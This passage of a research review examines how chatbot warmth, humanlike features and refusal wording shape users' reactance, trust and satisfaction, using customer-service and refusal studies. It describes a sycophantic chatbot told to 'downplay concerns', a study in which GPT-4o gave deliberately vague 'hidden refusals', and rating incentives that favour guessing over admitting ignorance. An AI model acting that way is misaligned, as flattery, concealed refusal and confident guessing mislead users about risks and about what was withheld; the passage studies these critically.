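The result for praise is weak evidence that friendliness has no effect on reactance, because participants rated the two chatbots as almost equally complimentary. The complimentary one scored 4.97 out of 7 and the one meant to be neutral scored 4.81, a gap of 0.16, compared with 0.70 in a pretest with other people. If most participants barely noticed the extra praise, it was unlikely to reduce their reactance. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, so the two differed in more than praise.

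The results for trust were mixed. The complimentary chatbot gave people a stronger sense of being with someone (4.10 against 3.56), which was associated with more trust. But praise combined with agreement made people suspicious. Among those who received compliments, the chatbot that agreed scored lower for authenticity than the balanced one (3.55 against 4.03). Among those who did not, it scored higher (4.09 against 3.71). One participant compared the agreeable flatterer to a "yes man." People seem to discount agreement when it comes with a lot of praise and to take it more seriously when the tone is dry.

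Sun and Wang used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect could pass through an intermediate step, to connect these impressions to trust. They found that agreement raised trust through authenticity when the chatbot was neutral and lowered it when the chatbot was complimentary. Agreement was also linked, through lower reactance, to more confidence in the chatbot's reliability and more willingness to keep using it, but not to a stronger emotional bond. These results are less certain than a direct comparison of trust between the four versions, because the same people rated authenticity, reactance and trust in one questionnaire, and a generally good or bad impression of the chatbot could have influenced all three ratings.

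Agreeing with the user is the wrong way to reduce reactance to a safety warning. The researchers instructed the agreeing chatbot to emphasize only benefits and "downplay concerns" when a user supported self-driving cars. In a conversation about quitting an antidepressant, the same instruction would calm the user by removing the warning that caused the irritation. Developers therefore have a reason not to use low reactance as a goal on its own, since a sycophantic model could score well on it by never objecting.

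The balanced chatbot listed a technology's advantages and drawbacks, which is not a warning either, and nobody had to decide whether to take a risk. A chatbot that tells someone their plan is dangerous disagrees more sharply and may provoke more resistance. But 2.75 is still low, and some participants liked a chatbot that acknowledged their opinion and then offered another. That combination is close to a friendly warning, although their praise doesn't show that it changed their minds. Attitudes toward self-driving cars did not shift significantly overall.

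Sun and Wang also measured how many people kept or strengthened their initial opinion. About 73% did after talking to the neutral-toned chatbot that agreed with them, compared with 57% after talking to the neutral-toned, balanced one. This is only weak evidence that agreement in a neutral tone entrenches beliefs, because the analysis was exploratory and the average size of the opinion change did not follow the same pattern.

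A chatbot doesn't have to please people to influence them. *A robot that says bad!* (2009) reports two experiments on saving energy in which negative feedback was more persuasive than positive feedback, especially when it was social rather than factual. Cox and colleagues describe another study in which people exercised harder for an impolite robot than for a polite one. Both tasks rewarded extra effort, and criticism may be better at getting people to try harder than at getting them to abandon a plan. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the least irritating message is always the most effective.

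### Faces, voices and commanding language

A chatbot can also have a face or a voice, and earlier research on robots has had mixed results on whether such features make commands easier to accept. In *The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010), people programmed a washing machine while a robot advised them. Highly threatening advice caused more reactance than milder advice, and more attempts to win back the threatened freedom (restoration). Participants were angriest when the threatening robot also expressed a goal that conflicted with theirs. Warnings often create this conflict, because the chatbot is advising against something the user wants to do.

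In a later online experiment, the same researchers gave people energy-saving advice for a washing machine as plain text, with a still picture of a robot, or with a short film of it. Both the picture and the film increased reactance, and Cox and colleagues report that the increase was greatest when the language was controlling. They also report that an experiment by Ghazali and colleagues on dietary advice found the opposite, with commanding language causing more reactance as text than from a robot with nonverbal cues.

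One possible explanation is that the two experiments added different things to the text. A picture on a screen makes the order seem to come from someone but can do little to soften it, while a robot that moves or changes its expression may make the same order seem less harsh. The subject may also matter, since saving energy mainly benefits society, while diet affects the person receiving the advice. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, people found the direct chatbot less persuasive about societal choices (2.39) than about personal ones (2.84), and several objected to a machine telling them to vote.

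Later robot experiments suggest that nonverbal cues don't always soften commands. In *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), a robot with head movements, facial expressions and an emotional tone of voice caused more reactance than one that only spoke and blinked. The effect was stronger when people felt involved in the task, as someone deciding about their own medicine would. *Poker Face Influence* (2018) compared written advice with advice from the same two kinds of robot and found the least reactance with the simpler robot. A little social presence may help while more of it makes the adviser seem pushy, but two robot experiments are limited evidence for this pattern.

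The number of cues may also matter less than what they express. *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* compared robots with different facial expressions. The friendly-looking robot, with upturned eyebrows and lips, was more persuasive, earned more trust and caused less reactance than the one whose eyebrows and lips turned down. *Assessing the effect of persuasive robots interactive social cues* uses "social cues" more broadly, to include copying the user's head movements and giving praise at the right moment. Results for such different features need not agree, and none of these experiments varied the type of cue, the subject of the advice and the robot's physical presence separately.

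A developer therefore can't expect a portrait or a voice to make a firm warning more acceptable, and adding one may not increase trust either. In *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language* (2017), people playing a game chose the robot with the most social cues as the most expert adviser, but the text-only adviser as the most trusted.

*Social Robots as Decision-Making Companions* (Ghazali, Hafizalshah and colleagues, 2025) recommends softening firm language with praise. In the experiment, 60 people played a decision game for half an hour with a small robot that used more or less controlling language, with or without praise. People responded positively to every combination, so the results don't particularly support firm language with praise. With about fifteen people per combination, the experiment could also have missed a sizable difference. In a warning, much would depend on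 what the chatbot praised. "I'm glad you told me before stopping" praises the user for speaking up, whereas "That's a thoughtful plan" praises the plan the warning is meant to prevent.

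## Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

People are often already upset when they turn to a chatbot. Someone who asks how to stop an antidepressant may have just spent an hour on hold with the clinic. In the experiments on wording, participants started out calm and their anger stayed low. Customer service researchers have studied angrier people, and their best-known paper on chatbots found that giving a chatbot a name and a face can make angry customers less satisfied. The paper is about human features rather than warmth, and its outcomes are commercial, so applying it to safety messages requires some care.

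### A phone company's chat records

In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues first analyzed 461,689 conversations between a mobile phone company's chatbot and its customers in one European country, from September 2016 to August 2017. The chatbot appeared as a cartoon of a young woman in casual clothes, with a name and a profile page that listed its likes and dislikes. Customers could rate each conversation from one to five stars. Only 7.5% did, and their average rating was 2.2.

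Every customer saw the same cartoon woman, so the researchers couldn't compare a humanlike chatbot with a plain one. Instead, they counted how often each customer used the chatbot's name, assuming that people who use a name are treating the chatbot more like a person. They measured anger with a program that uses a word list to calculate what share of the words in a text express anger.

Among customers who wrote angry words, those who used the chatbot's name gave lower ratings, but using the name made no detectable difference among other customers. The analysis accounted for how well the chatbot had understood each customer and which customers tended to leave ratings. Even with 34,639 ratings, the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), possibly because customers used the name only about three times per hundred conversations.

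These records don't show that human features caused the low ratings. Some angry customers may have used the chatbot's name as a rebuke, as a parent does, without thinking of the chatbot as a person. Anger was also related to the number of exchanges and to how unevenly the software understood the customer, so some of it arose during the chat. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which they controlled who was angry and what the chatbot looked like.

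### Four experiments with "Jamie"

In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken and that the replacement would come too late. Half read a version meant to make them angrier, in which the camera had also shipped late and customer service had put them on hold and passed them from one representative to another. Each person then used a simulated chat, typing some answers and choosing others from menus. At the end, the chatbot promised that a representative would be in touch, leaving it unclear whether the problem would be solved.

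Half the participants chatted with "the Automated Customer Service Center." The others chatted with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant," which had a humanlike portrait and called itself "I." The researchers had tested several portraits and picked one that people rated as neither warm nor cold and neither male nor female.

Angry participants rated Jamie about half a star lower than the plain chatbot. The others rated Jamie slightly higher, but that difference could easily have been chance. The second group can only roughly be called "not angry", because in a pretest, readers of the supposedly neutral story rated their likely anger at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 6.06 for the angrier version. The next story, about a customer trying to find out whether a camera has a certain feature and will arrive in time, produced a clearer contrast (3.63 against 5.46).

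The researchers also ran the first experiment with a sad story instead of the angry one. Sad participants were more satisfied with Jamie than with the plain chatbot, the reverse of the result for angry participants. A developer who removed the human features for every upset customer might therefore make things worse for the sad ones.

The other three experiments measured opinions of the company or willingness to buy from it. The table gives the average scores.

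| Participants | Outcome | Plain chatbot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Stars for the chatbot (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Not made angry | Stars for the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad | Stars for the chatbot (1 to 5) | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry, question left unclear | Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry | Willingness to buy the camera (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| Angry | Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 3.90 |
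| Angry, told not to expect much | Opinion of the company (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.32 |

### Why angry people punish the chatbot

Crolic and colleagues explain the results as an expectancy violation. A name and a face lead customers to expect more of the chatbot, so they are more disappointed when it performs no better than a plain one. Calm customers are disappointed too, but they overlook it. Anger makes people quicker to blame others and retaliate, so angry customers give lower ratings and buy elsewhere.

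An experiment with 192 people tested the steps separately. Before the chat, participants rated how much they expected the chatbot to take action, be proactive and say things to calm them down. They expected more from Jamie (5.50 out of 7) than from the plain chatbot (4.94). Afterward they rated what it had actually done, and the two chatbots scored about the same (3.88 and 4.09). The gap between expectation and performance was about twice as large for Jamie. This gap did not differ detectably between angry and calm participants, yet only the angry ones became less willing to buy the camera when they had dealt with Jamie, a pattern that fits the theory well.

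The evidence that raised expectations caused the drop is weaker. A mediation analysis linked the chatbot's human features to angry participants' willingness to buy through their expectations, but the 95% confidence interval (0.001 to 0.171) barely excluded zero. This indirect link was not significantly stronger for angry participants than for calm ones, although it should be if the theory is right.

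If unmet expectations are the problem, a humanlike chatbot that meets them should not lower customers' opinion of the company. In another experiment, 419 people read the angry story, and half then got clear answers about the camera's features and delivery date. In that half, opinions of the company did not depend on which chatbot had helped. Among those who got unclear answers, opinions were worst after Jamie with a portrait, best after the plain chatbot, and in between after Jamie with only a name. The name alone made no statistically reliable difference. The overall test of whether clear answers changed the effect of the human features also fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

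The last experiment tested lowering expectations in advance. Some of its 302 participants, all of whom had read the angry story, first saw a message in which Jamie promised to do its best but added "I'm just a bot" and asked them not to get their hopes too high. The plain chatbot gave an equivalent message. With this disclaimer, people expected no more of Jamie than of the plain chatbot, and they rated the company about equally. Ratings of the company were higher with the disclaimer than without it when the chatbot was Jamie (4.32 versus 3.90), but lower when the chatbot was plain (4.25 versus 4.63). A company with a plain chatbot would apparently gain nothing by lowering expectations in advance.

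As well as lowering expectations, the disclaimer reminded people that Jamie was a machine. If angry people blame a humanlike chatbot more because it seems to act deliberately, that reminder would reduce the blame even if expectations played no part. The experiment did not measure how deliberate the chatbot seemed, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Across the telecom records and the four experiments, the key p-values for whether anger, a solution or a disclaimer changed the effect of the human features range from 0.02 to 0.07. The results agree in direction, which makes them more credible. But effects with p-values this close to 0.05 often shrink when other researchers repeat the studies with larger samples, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

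### When the failure itself causes the distress

Later research found nearly the opposite. In *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues (2025) showed people screenshots of a chat in which a service agent failed to make a booking, then measured on a seven-point scale how much they wanted to avoid the company. In the first experiment, 286 business students in Asia saw a restaurant's agent fail to reserve a table. Avoidance was lowest when the agent was human (5.31), higher when it was a chatbot with a name and a portrait (5.62), and highest when it was a plain chatbot (5.95). The differences were clear only when the dinner was for a wedding anniversary, and were not significant for an ordinary meal.

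The other two experiments also varied conversation style, which makes them more relevant to warmth than anything in *Blame the Bot*. The friendly versions used phrases such as "Yes, Dear. Happy to help," and the businesslike ones, "Yes. At your service." One experiment used the restaurant story with 169 people in the United Kingdom. The other recruited 176 patients at a large hospital in South Asia, who imagined trying to book a follow-up appointment after either heart bypass surgery or treatment for a toothache. The table shows average brand avoidance, so lower numbers are better for the company.

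| Participants and style | Humanlike chatbot | Plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| UK, friendly | 4.92 | 5.66 |
| UK, businesslike | 5.24 | 5.33 |
| Hospital patients, friendly | 3.34 | 5.27 |
| Hospital patients, businesslike | 3.58 | 3.87 |
| Only patients who imagined bypass surgery, friendly | 2.88 | 5.88 |
| Only patients who imagined bypass surgery, businesslike | 3.54 | 3.87 |

Kuanr and colleagues conclude that a friendly style reduces the damage when a humanlike chatbot fails, but their averages suggest that this benefit is small. Friendly wording improved the humanlike chatbot's results by about a quarter to a third of a point in the two full samples, which is little compared with the spread of the answers. Among the hospital patients, it made the plain chatbot's results much worse, by 1.4 points. The wording may have seemed insincere coming from a faceless booking system that had just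 failed someone recovering from heart surgery. "Dear" may also sound condescending to some readers, and the researchers acknowledge that people from different cultures may hear such phrases differently. Results from one form of address aren't enough to conclude that warmth in general backfires.

Timing could explain why human features hurt in one set of studies and helped in the other. In *Blame the Bot*, participants were angry before the chat began. In the booking experiments, nobody tried to anger participants first, and the failure itself was the upsetting event. Kuanr and colleagues found that the type of chatbot affected psychological distress, which was linked to avoidance. Among the hospital patients, they found that anger could not explain the effect. This fits with *Blame the Bot*, where sad participants also preferred the humanlike chatbot. Perhaps angry people look for someone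 to blame while distressed people look for company, but none of these studies compared the two emotions under the same kind of failure.

The methods also differ in that Crolic and colleagues had people take part in a chat that ended ambiguously, while Kuanr and colleagues showed participants someone else's chat that clearly failed. Looking at a screenshot for a minute is unlikely to produce much real anger. The humanlike and plain chatbots in the booking studies also had different names, which could have affected the results.

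People may also blame the company. *Rage Against the Machine* (Pavone, Munzel and Meyer-Waarden, 2023) compared failures by chatbots and human agents in three experiments. Customers blamed the company more when a chatbot failed them than when a human agent did, because they didn't think the chatbot had intentions or control over what happened. They mainly felt frustrated. Humanlike visual cues seemed to reduce the blame on the company, and seeing the chatbot as humanlike also helped people deal with the problem and calm themselves down. A user who suspects that a refusal only protects the company from lawsuits similarly attributes the decision to the company behind the chatbot.

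### Bad news from a machine

A warning or a refusal is usually bad news, even when the chatbot is working properly. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) studied one kind of bad news, offers that were worse than customers expected. They give the example of an Uber ride home that costs three times as much as the ride downtown. People were more satisfied with a worse-than-expected offer, and more likely to accept it, when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. When an offer was better than expected, they responded better to a person.

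According to the researchers, people see little intention behind what a machine does. A person who triples a price seems greedy and one who cuts it seems generous, but a machine seems neither, so both reactions are milder. Human features make an AI seem more deliberate, which helps it get credit for good news. But the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience*, drawing on this line of research, warns that humanizing an AI that delivers bad news can make customers suspicious. Perceived intention is also the alternative explanation for the angry customers' reaction to Jamie, since a chatbot that seems to act deliberately is easier to blame.

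*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 943 results from 327 studies, supports the general finding about bad news. The studies compared robots, chatbots or algorithms with human staff. The meta-analysis expresses each comparison as a correlation, which is negative when customers responded better to the human. Chatbots averaged -0.12, a small disadvantage. When the outcome was bad for the customer, the disadvantage disappeared, and the predicted correlation for chatbots was 0.07. The bad outcomes were service failures, disappointing offers and denials of service, such as a rejected loan application.

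This seems to conflict with Kuanr and colleagues' finding that customers avoided a company more after a chatbot's failure than after a human's. The kind of bad news may explain the difference. A failed booking suggests that the chatbot is incompetent, and being a machine doesn't excuse that. A high price or a rejected loan is a decision, and people may find it easier to accept from something that can't be greedy or hold a grudge. The meta-analysis combines both kinds, so it doesn't test this explanation. If the explanation is right, users will accept a refusal more readily when they think the chatbot is applying a rule consistently than when it seems to be malfunctioning.

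Gelbrich and colleagues also found that different human features have different effects. Chatbots did better relative to humans when they had a name, but worse when they looked more human. The effect of appearance was U-shaped, with the worst results for a moderately humanlike appearance, such as a cartoonish or stylized figure like the phone company's. The finding about names agrees with the experiment in which Jamie's name alone did no reliable harm. Findings about portraits therefore may not apply to a text chatbot that has only a name. In *The Physical, Emotional, and Autonomous Anthropomorphism of Service Chatbots*, Hu, Acikgoz and Yu similarly argue that results in the field have been inconsistent because researchers treat humanlikeness as a single quality, when people can see a body, feelings or independence in a chatbot separately.

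The same group of researchers has since asked whether an automated agent must seem human to seem warm. Their meta-analysis, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026), added studies published after June 2023, for a total of 1,191 results. Impressions of warmth, competence and humanlikeness appeared to form in parallel, so people may find a machine warm without finding it humanlike. If so, a developer could make a chatbot kinder without adding humanlike features such as a face. Automated agents also compared more favorably with human agents in tasks that could hurt a customer's self-esteem, presumably because customers don't expect a machine to judge them. This could matter to someone admitting to a relapse or to thoughts of self-harm, though the meta-analysis concerns customer service.

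### From unhappy customers to refused users

Suppose the user who wants to stop an antidepressant is angry after an hour on hold with the clinic and asks a chatbot called Jamie for a day-by-day schedule instead. According to *Blame the Bot*, the name and portrait raise the user's expectations, the refusal disappoints them, and the user punishes Jamie. But the experiments did not test a caring tone. The portraits were deliberately neither warm nor cold, and the wording barely changed apart from the name and the word "I". The study therefore doesn't show whether a kind refusal would worsen the disappointment by raising expectations further or calm the anger that leads to punishment.

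The outcomes are also a poor match. Buying a camera benefits the company, so refusing to buy it is an obvious way to retaliate. Taking tonight's pill benefits the user, so an angry user has less reason to skip it out of spite, although reactance leads some people to do so anyway. The user could give Jamie one star and still phone the doctor. Similarly, the meta-analysis by Gelbrich and colleagues found that customers judged automated agents to be less warm and less competent than human staff, but their behavior, such as choosing or buying, did not differ detectably. For chatbots, though, this rests on only eight results. Users could still come to harm if they punish the chatbot by closing the chat and trying another one, because they would then miss any later warning.

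The refusal itself may also make a user angry. In *Blame the Bot*, calm participants were just as disappointed by Jamie as angry ones, but they did not punish it. That is mildly reassuring for a chatbot that refuses someone in a good mood. But those participants had been promised that a representative would contact them. A flat refusal might make a calm person angry enough to retaliate, and in a long supportive conversation it might also feel like a loss. The booking experiments are closer to this situation because the distress followed the failure. The humanlike chatbot did better in those experiments, but they didn't include a chatbot that could have helped and declined to.

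The chats in these experiments followed scripts, and Crolic and colleagues expected the problem to fade as chatbots improved. Failures caused by inability should now be rarer, since a language model can easily answer the question about the camera. But a safety refusal withholds something the model may well be able to provide, so improving the model's ability doesn't remove the disappointment. Greater ability may even increase the disappointment, since a user who knows that the model could write the schedule has more reason to see the refusal as a choice.

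The findings on bad news are slightly encouraging for warnings. If people don't suspect a machine of selfishness, they may accept an unwelcome message from it more calmly than from a person. But Garvey and colleagues regard this lack of suspicion as a consumer's "blind spot," and they question whether companies should use it to get people to accept bad offers. It could also lead people to accept a mistaken warning, and people who accept a warning calmly may still not act on it.

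The most useful finding for developers is probably that lower expectations removed the penalty for human features. Applying it with a blanket disclaimer such as "I'm just a bot" would be risky, because users who are told the chatbot is unreliable have a reason to ignore its warnings too. A conversation about medicines might instead open with a narrower statement, such as "I can explain what this medicine does and help you prepare for a call to your doctor, but I can't set doses." This would prepare the user for the refusal without casting doubt on the chatbot's other answers. To test this, researchers would have to show the statement to only some users, let all of them ask for the schedule, and record how many contact a doctor as well as how they rate the chatbot.

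## How users judge refusals worded in different ways

Most of the customers in those experiments met a chatbot that was unable to help. Researchers have also studied how people respond when language models decline a request. Some asked people to rate refusals with different wording, and others looked at what users did next. These studies mainly compare what a refusal contains, such as a reason or an alternative, and offer less evidence on whether a kinder tone helps.

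### Bare refusals and moral refusals

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with three longer styles. A factual refusal described the model's limits, an opinionated one called the request inappropriate, and a diverting one suggested something else. They ran one study on requests beyond the model's abilities and another on requests that its policies ruled out. Participants found the brief refusal especially frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the others. They generally appreciated the diverting one.

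Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labeled replies to recognize refusals and the reasons for them, then applied it to almost 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against an ordinary reply, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals won 4%.

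Pasch suggests that users take a technical refusal as information about the software and an ethical one as a judgment of them. This counts against the idea, which customer service research made plausible, that people would accept a rule more easily than an inability. But the two kinds of refusal follow different requests, so the reason for refusing may not explain the whole gap. The website also exaggerates the penalty for refusing, because voters see the refusal beside an answer to the same request, while users elsewhere usually see only the refusal.

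Users were more forgiving of ethical refusals when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the topic of the request. Detail may have helped partly because people comparing replies tend to prefer longer ones, whatever they contain.

### Five replies to the same question

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with five kinds of reply. The examples below show how each kind might answer a request for a day-by-day schedule for coming off an antidepressant. The researchers did not use this request.

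| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't write a schedule, because reducing the dose too fast could make you ill." |
| Redirection | "I can't write a schedule, but I can help you prepare questions for your doctor." |
| Partial compliance | "People usually reduce these medicines gradually, and the pace depends on the person." |
| Full compliance | A complete schedule with doses and dates |

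The 480 participants, all in the United States, each used four chatbots that covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, one with a harmless motive and the other with a harmful motive. For instance, a participant who asked how to make fire without matches might play a camper learning survival skills or a criminal planning to burn evidence. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

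For some participants, the chatbot fully answered the questions with harmless motives and refused the others in some form. For the rest, it did the reverse. Each participant therefore saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows how far each kind of refusal scored above or below a full answer on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Direct refusal | With a reason | Redirection | Partial compliance |
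|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | -3.68 | -3.08 | -2.79 | -1.42 |
| Satisfaction | -3.45 | -2.68 | -2.74 | -1.41 |
| Ethical appropriateness | -2.36 | -1.45 | -1.71 | -0.62 |
| Transparency | -2.63 | -1.10 | -1.77 | -0.94 |
| Willingness to use it again | -2.98 | -2.19 | -2.25 | -1.21 |
| Frustration | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |

Of the types of refusal, users disliked partial compliance least on every measure. It lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did, which is what Zheng and colleagues mean by saying it reduces negative perceptions by over 50%. Giving a reason improved ratings of transparency most and ratings of helpfulness only a little, as one would expect, since the user still doesn't get the answer.

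Overall, people's motives explained only 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the chatbot's behavior, while the kind of reply explained about 22%. However, motive seemed to affect how people judged particular replies. Zheng and colleagues conclude from a more detailed analysis that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. But their coefficients, added up for each combination of motive and reply, suggest the opposite for direct refusals. People with harmful motives rated direct refusals about 1.1 points more appropriate and were about 0.7 points more satisfied with them. They also rated full compliance slightly less appropriate, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

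Even so, participants acting out harmful motives liked full compliance best. The questions were mild, including "How do vaccines work?" and questions about balanced diets and classic jokes, and the researchers checked that no reply contained harmful content. Full compliance with someone playing an anti-vaccine campaigner, for example, meant giving an accurate account of vaccines. The result is good evidence that people dislike refusals of ordinary questions, but weak evidence about refusals of dangerous requests, particularly because participants did not have the motives they acted out and would lose nothing if the chatbot refused.

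### Is a hidden refusal honest?

Zheng and colleagues produced partial compliance by instructing GPT-4o to avoid any statement of refusal and to make its replies "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete." They describe the effect as an "illusion of compliance." When participants rated how far the chatbot had done what they asked, partial compliance scored only 1.3 points below full compliance, while a direct refusal scored 4.2 points below. Participants also found partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason, although it concealed that it was a refusal.

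Such a reply can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A user who reads that people usually reduce antidepressants gradually may conclude that no more precise advice exists and make up their own schedule. A direct refusal is less pleasant, but the user knows that something is missing and can ask a pharmacist for it.

A hidden refusal also fails as a warning. The example of partial compliance in the table mentions no hazard or consequence and gives the user no instruction. Users may rate it well because it contains nothing unwelcome. A developer who chose refusals by their ratings could therefore end up with a chatbot that people like but that seldom warns them.

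Partial compliance has some advantages. Zheng and colleagues compare it to the tactful vagueness people use when a plain "no" would strain a relationship. A chatbot often can't tell why someone is asking, and general information helps people with good reasons while being of limited use to those with bad ones. An open refusal may also show a determined user which part of the request to reword. In some conversations, drawing attention to the missing details could itself do harm. For example, a person with an eating disorder who learns that the chatbot is withholding calorie targets might go looking for them.

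These are good reasons to offer general information, and sometimes to be brief about what is missing, but weaker reasons to let users believe an incomplete answer is complete. In the antidepressant case, the chatbot could give the same general information and add, "I've left out doses and dates because your doctor needs to set them." The user would then know what the chatbot had withheld, why, and whom to ask.

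It is unclear how much a sentence admitting the refusal would lower users' satisfaction with partial compliance. The closest reply in the experiment is redirection, which openly declines and then offers something related. Its satisfaction penalty was almost twice that of partial compliance. Some of this difference may come from admitting the refusal, but redirection also gave people information about a different topic, so they received less of what they had asked for. Adding the honest sentence to half of the partial replies and comparing them with the other half would separate the two explanations.

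Zheng and colleagues found that nine language models seldom used partial compliance when the user's motive was harmful. Six reward models, the programs that score replies during training, often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. The researchers see this as a mismatch with what users want. The low ranking could also be a reasonable penalty for evasiveness, in which case a developer who removed the penalty to please users would be teaching the model to evade.

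### Refusals for lack of knowledge

A chatbot may also refuse because it does not know the answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied such refusals over a series of exchanges, which is closer to ordinary use than a single reply. Each of 599 people in the United States read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, together with an AI system's replies. Equal numbers of replies were true and false. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. It refused by stating plainly that it could not answer, and in some groups it added that it had not found enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.

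People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was about 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones, and about 1.9 points higher for answers of both kinds together than for refusals. People also rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, so they had some sense that something was wrong.

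This does not mean that people knowingly prefer false answers. The average accuracy rating across all the answers was 3.5, which puts the false ones at roughly 3.1, near the middle of the scale. Participants were unsure about these answers, and many may have thought they were probably right. They also rated their satisfaction with "the AI's answer," which a refusal does not contain. Still, the result is a problem for developers who train models on user ratings, because guessing will earn a model better ratings than responding "I don't know."

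Giving a reason for a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 exchanges, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, it raised satisfaction from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be chance. Even 1.91 is a low score. The reasons were short and repetitive, and people who saw the same two reasons twice each may have stopped finding them informative. Reasons specific to each question might stay informative for longer, but Nahar and colleagues kept the wording fixed to isolate the effect of giving a reason at all.

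Nahar and colleagues found no sign that people trust a system's answers more when it sometimes admits ignorance. People rated the accuracy of the remaining answers about the same whether the system refused none, two or four questions, and the gap between their ratings of true and false answers was similar in every group. Occasional refusals by a warm chatbot therefore probably won't, by themselves, make users more likely to believe its warnings.

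Refusals did not lower the overall rating of the system either, except among people with a strong need for definite answers, who preferred the system that never refused. These people also distinguished less sharply between true and false answers, so adjusting a chatbot to their preferences would expose them to more errors, which they would be less likely to notice. The overall rating combined warmth, competence, trust and usefulness because participants' ratings of these qualities were correlated. It can't show whether a refusal made the system seem colder or less able.

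None of these refusals concerned danger. A refusal for lack of information involves no objection to what the user wants to do, so the user has no plan to give up. The votes in Pasch's study suggest that people react more harshly to ethical refusals, so results from refusals for lack of information may understate how much users resent safety refusals. But a safety refusal can give a more persuasive reason, because it can explain how the user might come to harm.

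### How firmly robots should refuse

Robotics researchers have worried that a refusal might be too gentle, as well as too harsh. A robot in a home or workplace may receive an unethical command in person, possibly while other people watch. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) applies politeness theory to this situation. In that theory, people want others to think well of them (positive face) and want to act without interference (negative face). Rejecting a command on moral grounds threatens both, and the threat to negative face is close to what reactance researchers study.

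The recommendation is to match the force of the objection to the seriousness of the wrong. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) summarizes an earlier experiment in which people liked a robot less when the politeness of its refusal did not fit the severity of the request. This is a problem for a warm persona, which by definition keeps a consistent manner. A chatbot that refuses to help with a prank and a poisoning in the same affectionate tone may seem either preachy about the prank or unconcerned about the poisoning. But the finding is about how much people liked the robot, and it doesn't show which tone makes them abandon the command.

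*Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* also cites evidence that robots can influence people's moral norms. If chatbots have a similar influence, a hidden refusal that discusses a harmful request pleasantly and never objects could also make the request seem acceptable.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) compared a sympathetic refusal with a practical one. They gave 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, ten short descriptions of risky commands, each followed by one of three robot responses. In one description, a supervisor tells a robot to carry an overloaded crate. The robot obeys, expresses concern ("I'm worried this is unsafe – it could harm me or others"), or declines and offers to fetch a dolly.

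On a seven-point scale, people trusted the concerned robot (6.11) and the practical one (6.20) about equally, and both far more than the robot that obeyed (2.84). They found the concerned robot the most empathic and the practical one the safest. Sounding more caring thus did not seem to earn more trust. But the concerned robot named a hazard and the practical one offered a solution, so the refusals differed in content as well as tone. The study also had no plain refusal for comparison, so a sympathetic refusal might still work better than a bare "no."

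The robot results seem to contradict *Let Them Down Easy!*, where people preferred full compliance to every refusal. The results probably differ because the commands given to the robots were clearly dangerous, while most of the chatbot questions were harmless. The people rating the robots were also bystanders with no task of their own for the robot to interrupt. A user who wants to stop an antidepressant tonight differs from both groups, because the danger is real but the refusal blocks something the user wants.

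### Whether a kind tone helps

The experiments on reasons, alternatives and partial help show developers what to put in a refusal, but they provide only indirect evidence about how warm it should sound. Zheng and colleagues did not test a version that only added sympathy to a direct refusal. Wester and colleagues' opinionated refusal was probably the least friendly of their longer styles, but it also gave a different reason. When a longer refusal does better, people may be responding to the information, the apparent effort or the gentler manner. Cox and colleagues' polite chatbot persuaded more people than their direct one, but it was advising against a plan rather than refusing to help.

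Existing chatbots sometimes change the tone of a refusal without changing its content. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that classifies refusals, examined 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o and found that 72% used the same sentence. When a request was emotional, the model occasionally added "I'm really sorry to hear that you're feeling this way" before its usual refusal, but it still didn't tell the user why it refused or where to go instead. Newer models more often vary their wording and give reasons, so the direct refusal that does badly in experiments is becoming a less realistic baseline.

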